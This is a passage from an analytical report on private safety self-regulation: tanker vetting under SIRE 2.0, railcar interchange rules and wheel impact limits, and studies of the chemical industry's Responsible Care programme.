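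Competition law is the likely reason. OCIMF has 111 members, many of which compete with each other and hire tankers from the same owners. If they agreed that the Marigold had failed and all refused to hire it, the owner could accuse them of a boycott. The competition notice in OCIMF's *Integrating Human Factors to Drive Safety in the Maritime Energy Sector*, slides for one of its events, lists blacklisting or boycotting customers and suppliers among the things members must avoid. OCIMF has also filed SIRE's guidelines with the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission, and it cites competition law as its reason for declining to say who should pay for an inspection.

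Because each company decides separately, a strict one can turn down a ship without first persuading 110 others. This avoids the temptation to agree on a standard that nearly everyone already meets. One unfair report is also less likely to shut a good ship out of the whole market. The drawback is that a bad ship can keep operating if it finds one tolerant customer at a time.

### A different set of questions for each ship

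Under the old version of SIRE, inspectors marked each of 282 items on an oil tanker "Yes", "No", "Not Seen" or "Not Applicable". A crew could learn the questions in advance. SIRE 2.0 replaced that version on 2 September 2024, and OCIMF's software now compiles a different questionnaire for each inspection.

Core questions cover the most serious risks and appear in every inspection of a ship to which they apply. Rotational questions change between inspections in ways crews cannot predict. Conditional questions test claims the operator has made about the ship's history or its own checks. OCIMF can also temporarily add a campaign question to every inspection, for instance after an accident. If a ship does badly on a core question, the next inspector sees that result.

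A question can have up to three parts: hardware, process and human. For the Marigold's fire pump, an inspector would check whether the pump works, whether the ship has a proper procedure for testing it, and whether the officer responsible can start it. Inspectors grade the human part by recording whether the officer did better than expected, largely as expected or worse. They also choose from a list of factors that may explain the result, such as fatigue or habits that differ from the official procedure. An oil company that buys reports on 20 ships under one manager can then see whether the same weakness keeps appearing.

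The inspector records all this on a tablet, which also logs the time of each observation, the ship's position at the start and end of the visit, and the number of steps the inspector takes. OCIMF can use this data to find inspectors who rush or skip parts of the ship.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Tanker operators' results have improved under the new system, at least as recorded in inspection reports. Rolf Westfal-Larsen Jr., chairman of INTERTANKO, an association of independent tanker owners, told the Greek shipping magazine Naftika Chronika that 108 member companies had submitted more than 7,200 reports from 2025 to the association's comparison tool (Theodoropoulos 2026). The average number of negative observations per inspection fell about 17 percent, from 6.33 in late 2024 to 5.24 in 2025. Negative observations on core questions fell by 35 to 40 percent over the year.

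Human factors accounted for 37 percent of negative observations in 2025, according to Maritime Trainer's *SIRE 2.0 Analysis*, a summary of INTERTANKO's figures by a company that sells crew training. Positive observations, which inspectors record when someone performs a task unusually well, rose from 0.27 to 0.88 per inspection.

These figures probably overstate how much safer the ships became. The comparison starts just after the launch, when crews were still unfamiliar with the system. AJOT's *First SIRE 2.0 inspections point to significant challenges for tanker crews* reported that some crews scored badly because they seemed not to know that they had to order spares when they found defective equipment. Average scores would rise whether crews learned to order spares promptly, which may well make a ship safer, or learned only how to answer the question, which does not. INTERTANKO's sample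 also covers less than a third of the year's inspections.

In OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0 Programme Survey 2024/25*, 62 percent of the companies that commission inspections agreed that the resulting reports accurately describe a ship's safety and operating standards. Among companies that only buy reports, 82 percent agreed, but the percentages suggest that just 17 of those companies replied. Among operators, 67 percent thought the reports reflected the condition of their own ships.

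### How a tanker manager scores itself

An inspector on a ship learns little about the office that hires its crew and approves its repairs, so OCIMF has a second programme, Tanker Management and Self Assessment (TMSA), in which the managing company scores itself. The current edition, TMSA3, divides management into 13 elements, such as navigation, maintenance and emergency preparedness. Each element has four levels, and a company that claims a level should meet all the requirements at that level and below. OCIMF had no plans to update TMSA in 2025, according to BIMCO's *Tanker Safety Network* (2025).

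Element 4, on reliability and maintenance, shows how a customer can check a score. Its first level calls for a system through which ships report defects (item 4.1.2), and its fourth and highest level calls for specialist audits on board (item 4.4.5). The Marigold's manager claims level 4 and declares before the SIRE inspection that a specialist audited the ship in March.

That declaration can trigger a conditional question, so the inspector asks to see the audit report. The report exists, but the inspector also finds that a legally required alarm is broken and that nobody has entered the fault in the defect system. This counts as a negative observation on the ship and gives an oil company reason to doubt the manager's score, because a manager whose crews do not report defects may not even deserve level 1. The oil company can ask for an explanation, send its own staff to audit the manager's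 office, or stop hiring the manager's ships.

Operators published 934 of these self-assessments in 2025. Companies have a reason to score themselves generously, and American nuclear utilities were too generous when they first evaluated their own training in the 1980s. The scores are therefore most useful when a customer compares them with what inspectors found on the ships. For example, a customer would learn more from seeing a high maintenance score alongside repeated reports of broken equipment than from seeing either alone.

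### Do inspections prevent accidents?

The best figures on the value of ship inspections come from government inspectors. *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections* (Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij, 2011) estimates the cost of the accidents that inspections prevent for five types of ship. It combines data on more than half a million ship arrivals with the insured values of ships, their cargoes and their liabilities for pollution and other harm.

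Knapp and colleagues found that port state control inspections, which governments carry out on foreign ships in their ports, saved $70,000 to $190,000 on average. The median saving was only $20,000 to $45,000, so a minority of ships accounted for much of the benefit. Savings were higher for older and larger ships.

These figures do not apply directly to SIRE. A port state control inspector can detain a dangerous ship, while a SIRE inspector can only describe it. But a SIRE inspection takes longer, and several customers may act on the results. The study also estimates what inspections save on average, whereas the dispute over tanker vetting is mostly about the value of inspecting a ship again soon after its last inspection.

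Vetted and unvetted tankers probably differ in age, upkeep and cargoes from the start, so comparing them has the same weakness as comparing ships inside and outside the P&I clubs. A change in one oil company's vetting policy might allow a fairer test.

Spills from tankers have become rarer. ITOPF (2026), an organisation that advises on spills and keeps the main statistics, counted three large spills (more than 700 tonnes) and three medium ones (7 to 700 tonnes) in 2025. The six spills totalled about 4,000 tonnes of oil. Spills of these sizes averaged about 79 a year in the 1970s and 6.3 a year in the 2010s.

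Vetting can explain only part of this fall. The annual number had already dropped to about 45 in the 1980s, before SIRE existed. Several other things then changed at around the same time as SIRE spread:

- **Double hulls.** The Oil Pollution Act began to phase out single-hulled tankers in American waters, and international rules later did the same elsewhere. A second hull can keep the oil in after a minor collision or grounding, however careless the crew.
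- **Port inspections.** Governments began to coordinate their inspections and concentrate on the riskiest ships.
- **Liability.** Owners faced larger bills for spills, which gave them a reason to be careful even if their customers never looked at the ship.
- **Navigation.** Satellite positioning made it easier to stay off the rocks.

Legal rules and port inspections also work partly through vetting. For example, an oil company can refuse single-hulled ships before the law bans them, and a port inspector can read SIRE reports. This overlap makes it even harder to tell how much each measure has reduced spills. The 2020s have so far averaged seven spills a year, slightly more than the 2010s, but there are now so few spills that two or three accidents can change the trend.

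### Repeated inspections and rehearsed crews

Shared reports were meant to spare crews from repeated inspections, but shipowners have long complained that they do not. In 2013 INTERTANKO estimated that vetting cost $300 million a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *Is the $300M Tanker Vetting Industry Out of Control?*. It said that oil companies failed to share reports, left owners to pay for the inspections, and sometimes charged them for inspectors' luxury travel. Seatrade Maritime's *Tanker vetting and issues of trust* called the owners' anger understandable.

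If the shipowner pays for the inspection, an oil company has little reason to rely on someone else's report, because a new inspection costs it almost nothing and protects it if the ship later has an accident. The Erika ruling may have strengthened this motive, because a company that relied on a rival's five-month-old report might have trouble showing that it took enough care.

Grbić and colleagues counted 13 kinds of survey that an oil tanker undergoes, including those by port inspectors, classification societies and P&I clubs. Together they covered 1,853 items a year, and vetting accounted for 564 of them, the largest share. At least five of the surveys included the same 89 items. The researchers estimated that inspections cost at least $33,600 per tanker and suggested that owners might recover the money by cutting back on something more important for safety.

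They also argued that too many inspections can tire the crew. Inspections often take place while the crew is busy unloading in port, and officers must prepare for the inspector and accompany them around the ship. The extra work could plausibly cause accidents, but the evidence for this is thin. Grbić and colleagues cite Knapp and colleagues for the claim that over-inspection can increase the risk of an accident, which is hard to reconcile with the savings that Knapp and colleagues emphasise in their own summary. The first inspection of a year might prevent accidents while the fifth causes them, and an average would hide this.

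Repeat inspections remain a problem under SIRE 2.0. Ships averaged about 2.4 inspections in 2025, slightly more than the two a year that SIRE's users had treated as normal. In OCIMF's survey, only 37 percent of the companies that commission inspections agreed that the programme reduces repeat visits, and respondents thought it led to more repeat visits than the old version. Westfal-Larsen, who was otherwise positive about SIRE 2.0, told Naftika Chronika that the paperwork had not yet reached a sustainable level.

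Inspectors also see the ship at its best, because the operator knows the date, supplies its own photographs and can spend weeks preparing. Sea and Job reported that TMS Cardiff Gas, a manager of gas tankers, used to take up to a month to prepare a ship for SIRE 2.0. After it bought inspection software from Kaiko Systems, preparation took as little as 10 to 15 days and negative observations fell by 34 percent. The report reads like publicity for the software, and even if its figures are accurate, they don't show whether the ships became safer or only better prepared.

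Preparing for an inspection can have lasting benefits. If a crew repairs a fire pump because an inspector is coming, the pump will still work after the inspector has gone, although the crew may forget a rehearsed answer about how to start it by the next voyage. SIRE 2.0's unpredictable questions make rehearsal harder, but crews still have plenty of warning before an inspection. Unannounced visits would better show how a ship normally runs, but they would be difficult to arrange on a tanker that is in port for a day or two and needs its whole crew to unload.

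## Equipment rules for railcars exchanged between railroads

A North American freight car often travels over several railroads' tracks on one trip, passing from one railroad to the next in a handover called interchange. Each railroad therefore hauls cars that other companies own and maintain. If one of these cars breaks, any resulting accident happens on the track of the railroad hauling it.

The Association of American Railroads, a trade association, publishes the conditions on which its members accept cars. Its *Rules of Interchange for Railroad Cars* (1972) already had the two volumes still in use, a Field Manual on the care and repair of cars and an Office Manual on repair prices, billing and disputes. Car owners and repair firms sign the Interchange Agreement as well as railroads, according to the *RSI QA Newsletter* (2023) of the Railway Supply Institute, a trade group for railcar makers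 and suppliers. Owners who sign agree in advance that other companies may repair their cars and bill them for the work.

### One bad wheel

A wheel with a flat spot strikes the rail every time it turns. Railroads measure these impacts with wheel impact load detectors, trackside sensors that record the force of each passing wheel in kips (thousands of pounds). A fully loaded 286,000-pound car puts about 36 kips on each of its eight wheels. In *WILD Empty Alerting for Four-axle Cars*, Sultana, Galván-Núñez and Poudel (2021) analysed readings from the 191 detectors then in North America.

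The limit is 90 kips. At that force, Rule 41 of the Field Manual lets a railroad replace the wheel even if the car needs no other repair. Lower and higher readings have other consequences:

| Peak force | Response |
|---|---|
| 65 to 80 kips | The owner receives a notice and can choose to repair the wheel |
| 80 to 90 kips | A shop may replace the wheel if the car is there for another reason |
| 90 to 140 kips | A railroad may send the car to a shop for this repair alone |
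| Over 140 kips | The railroad inspects the train and moves it slowly to a place where it can leave the car |

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the government's rail safety regulator, described the 80- and 90-kip limits as current industry practice in the Federal Register's *Safety Advisory 2023-04; High-Impact Wheels Causing Damage to Rails and Track Structures* (2023). The other two levels come from a shared alert system, according to Railinc's *EHMS FAQs*. Railinc runs the system, and its training slides (2026) still show alerts starting at 65 kips.

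*Effectiveness of Wayside Detector Technologies on Train Operation Safety* (Singh 2022), a study for the FRA, traced one car through 156 detector readings over eight and a half years. Early on 23 May 2010, a detector measured 83 kips at one of the car's wheels, so a shop could have replaced the wheel only if the car had come in for another reason. About 21 hours later, the reading for that wheel was 91 kips, apparently because the train was going six miles an hour faster, and the car qualified for removal.

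After a reading like that, Railinc's system alerts the companies responsible for the car. The railroad hauling it sends it to a shop, which replaces the wheelset (an axle and its two wheels). The railroad then bills the owner at published rates through a monthly repair-bill exchange run by Railinc, according to Greenbrier's *AAR Circular Letter Summary* (2025). *Economic Analysis of High Impact Load Wheels* (Guins, 2005) put the average cost of a replacement at $1,001 in 2004, including labour. The rules have charged some repairs to the railroad handling the car instead of the owner, such as replacing wheels that slid along the rail and wore flat.

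### Why the bill matters

If a railroad couldn't bill a car's owner for repairs, it would have little reason to replace a bad wheel on another company's car. Suppose a bad wheel does $20 of damage to the track for every 1,000 miles it travels, and has 125,000 miles of life left. Replacing it for $1,000 would prevent $2,500 of damage. But a railroad that hauls the car for 400 miles suffers only $8 of that damage and would rather pass the car on, as would every other railroad on the route. If the owner pays, the first railroad to find the wheel can replace it and lose only the time the work takes.

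Owners also find this rule hard to avoid. A railcar is subject to the same 90-kip limit on every railroad that follows the manual, whereas the owner of a rejected tanker can look for a more tolerant oil company. Detectors check railcars without notice, so owners can't prepare them for inspection. The bill comes after the repair, so an owner can't keep a bad wheel running by disputing the charge.

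The rules' main weakness is that they may not require a railroad to act. Singh says a wheel must be removed at 90 kips once the car reaches its destination, but the FRA and Sultana and colleagues say only that the railroad may replace it. Railinc's *Equipment Health Management System* page also separates mandatory alerts from those that only permit a repair.

Thirty coal cars derailed at Gothenburg, Nebraska, on 21 February 2023. The FRA's preliminary investigation found that high-impact wheels had probably broken a bar joining two lengths of rail. One car had hit that joint with a force of 130.6 kips. Detectors had flagged its wheels in November, December and January, but it had stayed in service. Eight other cars in the train also had high-impact wheels. The FRA did not say why nobody had removed the cars, but taking a car out of a loaded train takes time even when the car's owner pays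 for the wheel.

Detectors can also miss bad wheels on empty cars, which hit the rail with less force. Sultana and colleagues found that 7.8 percent of the cars that passed a detector in the first half of 2020 did so only when empty. They calculated that a wheel registering 85 kips on an empty car had a 90 percent chance of reaching 90 kips once the car was loaded.

### Makers and repair shops

The Association also tries to keep bad parts off the cars. Its quality assurance standard, M-1003, lists the kinds of manufacturing and repair work that require certification. A company that loses its certification can no longer do that work, which gives the railroads leverage over suppliers as well as car owners.

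Auditors check that a company has the procedures the standard requires. In one finding, reprinted in the Railway Supply Institute's *RSI Quality Newsletter* (2022), a facility had no procedure for its component identification process. Since July 2021, the Association had required companies to track new and reconditioned pressure relief valves on tank cars. The Railway Supply Institute's *RSI QA Newsletter* (2026) lists courses for auditors in the United States, Canada and Mexico, along with a registry of certified companies.

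If a faulty part has already reached the fleet, the Association can send the industry an early warning letter, as it did in 2002 for bolsters made by National Castings of Mexico. A bolster is the crossbeam that carries the weight of the car body, so a broken one can derail a train. The Federal Railroad Administration (2003) noted that its advisory on these bolsters had referred readers to the Association's letters.

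Failed parts can help identify other bad ones. Under the *AAR Interchange Rules Revisions Update For 2019* (2019), a shop that removes an overheated wheel bearing must start a report within 15 days and mark the bearing with tape so that someone can take it apart later. Railinc's *Component Tracking FAQs* say that better records allow smaller recalls, because a maker that knows which cars carry a bad batch need not recall the rest.

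### Federal rules on the same wheel

Federal law also sets limits for wheels, but it relies mainly on visual inspection. A railroad may not put a car in a train if a wheel has a flat spot longer than 2.5 inches, or two adjoining flat spots each longer than 2 inches. The interchange rules have been stricter, with limits of 2 inches and 1.5 inches respectively. Someone must inspect the cars before departure, but if no trained inspector is on duty, a member of the train crew often does it, checking only for obvious defects such as a cracked wheel.

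The larger difference is that the FRA has no binding limit on wheel impact. Its advisories on detectors are guidance, so the 90-kip limit exists only in the private rules. A railroad can face a federal penalty for ignoring an illegal flat spot, but it may face no penalty for ignoring a 95-kip reading unless the wheel causes an accident.

### Derailments after the detectors arrived

Derailments fell sharply as detectors spread. Singh compared the number of detectors with the number of derailments from causes they might affect. Wheel impact detectors increased from 53 in 2003 to 169 in 2012. Over the same period, annual derailments caused by broken rails and related track faults fell from 154 to 72, and those caused by overheated bearings fell from 42 to 9. Derailments caused by faults in freight cars fell from 194 in 2004 to 64 in 2012.

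Dangerous wheels also became rarer. Singh had detector data on about 133,000 cars, a tenth of the North American fleet. In the worst winter month of 2005, detectors recorded 212 readings above 140 kips from these cars. By 2012 the winter peak was 43, even though many more detectors were in use. This is good evidence that railroads and owners were replacing the worst wheels.

It is harder to show that the detectors caused the fall in derailments. Railroads carried less freight after the 2008 financial crisis, and Singh does not adjust the derailment figures for traffic. Railroads were also inspecting rails for internal cracks, which would have prevented some of the same accidents. Derailments caused by stiff bolsters, which stop a car from steering properly, fell from 22 in 2003 to one in 2012. Singh partly credits another kind of detector, but the whole network had fewer than 30 of these,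 so something else probably contributed.

Broken wheel rims are a rough comparison, because they usually start as cracks inside the metal, which the detectors of the time couldn't find. On Singh's trend line, derailments from broken rims fell by only about 6 percent, while those from overheated bearings fell by 69 percent. If lower traffic explained the whole improvement, both should have fallen by similar amounts. But the number of broken-rim derailments varied widely, from 21 in 2011 to 6 in 2012, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the detectors helped. Broken rims were the most expensive equipment failure, causing $80 million of damage over the decade.

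### Who writes the rules and who pays

Private car owners complain that railroads write rules that mostly cost other people money. Almost all tank cars are privately owned. Railroads can bill an owner for a bad wheel, but owners have struggled to win the right to bill a railroad for delaying their cars. In 2021, four trade groups asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal regulator of railroad rates and services, to allow such charges. The Association, CSX and Union Pacific opposed the request, as Luczak reported in *Railroads to STB*. In June 2025 the Board could not reach a majority and left the case open, according to its *Petition for Rulemaking to Adopt Rules Governing Private Railcar Use by Railroads* (2025).

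Owners have had more success in disputes over the cost of moving cars to repair shops. In January 2025 the Surface Transportation Board (2025) told Union Pacific not to charge for moving empty private tank cars to and from shops unless it could show that the cars' providers were reimbursed. Union Pacific appealed a week later.

Suppliers have also accused the Association of favouring TTX, a company that railroads own. The Railway Supply Institute argued in 2024 that the rule on what railroads pay to use each other's cars had helped TTX to dominate the boxcar market. The Surface Transportation Board paused the case in April 2025 because the Association planned its own review of the rule.

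These disputes are about charges and market power and don't show that the wheel limit forces owners to make needless repairs. Guins's figures suggest that the limit is lenient. He compared the cost of replacing a wheel early with the savings on track, fuel, delays and other parts of the car. Replacement paid for itself at 63 kips for an average car and at 55 to 75 kips for most others. A car with an 85-kip wheel was roughly 15 times as likely to have an overheated bearing as a similar car without a high-impact wheel. Guins worked for a subsidiary of the Association, and the Association's members would benefit from a lower limit at car owners' expense, but owners would also receive many of the savings.

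The same figures support the complaint that the rules change slowly. The Association's own research put the break-even point at 85 kips in 1993 and 63 in 2005, but the limit was still 90 in 2023. Lowering it would be expensive for owners. In the first half of 2020, detectors recorded 147,656 wheel passes at 90 kips or more and 334,063 between 80 and 90. An 80-kip limit would have more than tripled the number of readings that allow immediate removal, though many readings came from the same wheels passing several detectors.

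An oil train accident had already led the FRA to ask for lower limits. In March 2015, 21 tank cars of crude oil derailed near Galena, Illinois, possibly because of a broken wheel, and some caught fire. The suspect car had registered a wheel impact of 84 kips within the previous 130 miles, which was too low for immediate removal. The FRA's *Mechanical Inspections and Wheel Impact Load Detector Standards for Trains* (Federal Register, 2015) recommended an 80-kip limit for trains carrying large amounts of flammable liquid, and an immediate stop at 120 kips.

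The Association can act quickly when a change is less contentious. A committee approved a revised rule on brake shoes in April 2026, and it took effect on 1 July, according to Greenbrier's *AAR Circular Letter Summary* (2026). Delays probably come from getting agreement on who should pay, rather than from the procedure.

### East Palestine

On 3 February 2023 an overheated wheel bearing failed on a Norfolk Southern train, which derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Fire spread among the tank cars, and responders decided to release and burn the vinyl chloride in five of them.

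Railroads look for overheated bearings with trackside hot box detectors, which measure bearing temperature. The Norfolk Southern train that derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, passed three of them. The second, at Salem, Ohio, measured the bearing at 103 degrees Fahrenheit above the outside temperature, although video showed a fire under the car, The Independent reported. Heat takes time to reach the outside of the axle, where the detector can measure it. The reading triggered only a non-critical alert to the office monitoring the detectors, Roll Call (2024) reported. The crew had no warning until the train reached the detector in East Palestine, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio*.

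The interchange rules allowed a railroad to remove a bearing after a hot box reading and specified how the shop should handle it afterwards. But each railroad decided where to put its detectors and what temperature should stop a train, and no federal rule covered either decision. Progressive Railroading reported that the FRA found Norfolk Southern's procedures, and too few staff to pass on detector readings, may have contributed to the accident. The billing system does little about this kind of failure because it charges owners for bad equipment, not railroads for monitoring their own trains badly.

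After the accident, the six largest railroads promised to space hot box detectors an average of 15 miles apart and to stop any train with a bearing more than 170 degrees above the outside temperature. Fortune (2024) doubted that either change would have prevented the derailment. The reading at Salem, for example, was 67 degrees below the new limit.

The NTSB asked the FRA to set binding rules for the detectors and for how railroads respond to them. The Association of American Railroads replied that its interchange standards allow railroads to make changes faster. In December 2025 the association expanded the standard format for hot box data. A common format could help railroads compare readings from several detectors and notice a bearing heating up before any single reading is high enough to stop the train.

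## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care is a set of safety and environmental codes that chemical companies promise to follow. Its American version had much weaker inspections and penalties than the programmes in nuclear power, shipping or rail. It is easier to evaluate, though, because most American chemical companies stayed out, so researchers could compare members with non-members. In some concentrated industries, nearly every firm joins the same programme at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group.

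### Bhopal and the codes

Canada's chemical producers launched Responsible Care in 1985, the year after the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal. The American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1988, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) is the main early study of the American programme. It reports that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. The industry's own polls showed that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

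The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, emergency planning, distribution and the safe use of products. Together the codes listed more than 100 management practices. Many other countries' associations did not require their members to take part, according to a case study in *Voluntary Codes*.

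The American codes listed what companies had to manage but set no performance targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association.

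### Expulsion and outside checks

The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but according to King and Lenox, it had expelled none for this by 2000. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites another study from 2000 with the same finding. The association preferred to contact slow members and offer help, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

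Expulsion might not have hurt companies much anyway. Nash, who has studied American trade associations' environmental codes, notes that companies can get many of an association's benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining.

Campaigners found that members were also reluctant to answer questions. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group called 192 members' plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. The association introduced peer reviews of members' management in 1996, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) note in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that these were not audits and did not look for breaches of the law. When the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, still only a quarter of plants could and would provide the information.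 The calls tested openness rather than safety, but it is hard for neighbours to hold a company to a safety policy it won't describe.

### Which companies joined

A voluntary programme with weak checks may suffer from adverse selection, as insurance does. If outsiders cannot tell members apart, a heavy polluter gains more from the programme's reputation than a clean company that could point to its own record. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) lists this among the main challenges for such programmes, drawing partly on a 2003 study he wrote with Nash.

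King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be larger and to concentrate more on chemicals. They were also better known, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students whether they recognised each company. Even after allowing for these differences, companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members.

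This doesn't prove that the programme attracted polluters. Many companies were in Responsible Care because they already belonged to the association, which dates from 1872. King and Lenox found little evidence that companies that joined after 1990 were dirtier than existing members, or that those that left were cleaner. The association may already have had many heavy polluters when the programme began.

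A simple comparison of members and non-members would be misleading, because a member's plant might have polluted just as much outside the programme. The studies differ mainly in how they try to account for this.

### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their own emissions. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that level.

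Members improved more slowly than non-members on this measure, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for every lasting difference between companies. With that control, the estimate of the programme's effect relies only on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. Together, the results give no sign that membership reduced pollution and only weak evidence that it slowed members' progress.

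Weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to companies outside it. If so, comparing the two groups would count a benefit of the programme against it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

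Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion. Using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase equals roughly four years of that decline.

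They dealt with self-selection by using instruments, which are factors that influence whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow may join Responsible Care because it will have to do some of the work anyway. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey does not apply to the Louisiana plant, so any change there is more likely to come from membership.

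The method works only if Dow doesn't apply what it learns in New Jersey to Louisiana. Companies with only one plant also need different instruments, such as whether they belonged to the association before Responsible Care began. Statistical tests can reveal some bad instruments but cannot prove that the others are good.

The estimate also differs between versions of the study. An earlier working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used 2,735 plants and found no significant effect in its main analysis, with a plausible range from a 2 percent reduction in pollution relative to output to a 12 percent increase. The finding that members did not clean up faster is therefore much better supported than the 15.9 percent figure.

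### Accidents at members' plants

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found that membership made accidents less likely. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

Members actually had more accidents than non-members. The benefit appears only after adjusting for differences between the two groups, and its size depends heavily on how the researchers make the adjustment:

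| Method | Members' accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison with non-members | 0.47 more |
| Matching members with similar non-members | 0.66 fewer |
| Using an instrument for membership | 2.99 fewer, or 69 percent |

Matching compares plants that look alike in the data, so it cannot correct for differences missing from the data. The instrument was the share of a company's toxic emissions that federal law classed as hazardous air pollutants. A company with a high share had to install strict pollution controls anyway, which made joining cheaper. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue in slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, that these controls would not prevent accidents. For example, a device that burns off fumes before they leave the plant does not stop pressure from building up in a reactor. But companies that emit a lot of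 hazardous pollutants may also run more dangerous processes, and the study can only partly adjust for that.

There are other reasons to doubt the larger estimate. The slides show that it is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than most researchers accept, and that the effect on fatal accidents alone was not significant. The estimates are also inconsistent. They imply that without Responsible Care, members would have had 4.3 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants each year, but 6.7 accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of the programme's codes, even though the second group is part of the first.

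The matching estimate is easier to believe, and a reduction of that size would still be valuable. Across the 1,037 member plants in the study, it amounts to about seven fewer serious accidents a year. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the savings at $180 million a year, using an average of $26 million in property damage per accident.

The benefit does not seem to have lasted. Li and colleagues used a similar model for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference in accidents between members and comparable non-members. They suggest the programme helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. The original effect may also have been smaller than it appeared.

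### Independent auditors from 2005

In June 2002, after this criticism, the association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors, starting in 2005. Andrew King writes in his article for the Tuck School of Business that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox contributed directly to the reform. When the Duke Chronicle covered that research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification.

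Every member had to pass its first audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Auditors from accredited firms visit each member's headquarters and some of its plants. They check that the company has a system for setting goals, acting on them, measuring the results and correcting problems. Members must also disclose environmental data, which the association publishes on its website. But certification sets no limit on emissions or accidents, so a company with a well-run system can pass while polluting more than its competitors.

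Two studies tested the effect of certification with the difference-in-differences method that Jin and Vasserman used on drivers. For example, if members' accidents fell by three after 2005 and non-members' by two, the researchers would credit certification with preventing one. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years.

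These studies have one advantage over the earlier ones because the association imposed certification on all its members at once, and a company could avoid it only by leaving. But serious accidents are rare, so the studies could easily miss a modest improvement. The association also changed its management codes and added security rules shortly before certification began, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the audits.

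By then, the programme also had less to add to what the law required. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that federal and other laws covered 13 percent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent in 2002. Once the law requires every company to take a precaution, members and non-members should differ less, even if both have become safer.

### Free riders and chief executives

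King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties, which let members free ride. They note that INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They propose that "informed outsiders", who can investigate a company but do not compete with it, should administer penalties.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think informal pressure can work on some problems, such as accidents. Executives from leading companies pressed laggards at quarterly regional meetings, and each chief executive had to sign the annual report, which drew senior managers' attention to safety. More attention can prevent accidents fairly cheaply, and workers have an obvious interest in helping. Fewer accidents also reduce a company's liability and insurance costs. Cutting pollution, however, often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the chemicals in the federal database, so a company might get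 no return on the spending.

This explains how the same programme could reduce accidents without reducing pollution, but it doesn't show that peer pressure was the cause. No study measured what happened at the executives' meetings or compared companies under more and less peer pressure. If preventing accidents saves a company money, members may have acted mainly for that reason, with the programme serving as a reminder.

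Shared reputation could have given executives a reason to press one another. Barnett and King found that an accident at one company did more damage to other companies' share prices after Bhopal, then less after Responsible Care began. They also found signs that accidents at members' plants did less harm to the rest of the industry. Investors apparently saw the programme as some protection, even though members' pollution was not falling any faster than other companies'.

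That success may have weakened the programme. Pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through penalties and damage to its reputation, whereas overfishing hurts fishermen directly. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by improving their public image instead of reducing pollution. If one company's accident no longer hurts the others much, their executives also have less reason to confront a careless colleague. This might help explain why the safety benefit faded, though nobody has tested the idea.

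The evidence on pollution fits the free-rider explanation well. The evidence on accidents suggests that a programme without penalties can still help when the precautions are cheap and mostly benefit the company that takes them, though these are also the precautions that least need an outside penalty.

### Business outside the programme

None of these studies describes an insurer, customer or regulator that refused to deal with American companies outside Responsible Care. Membership cannot have been a general requirement for doing business, because about nine in ten of the companies in King and Lenox's data operated without it.

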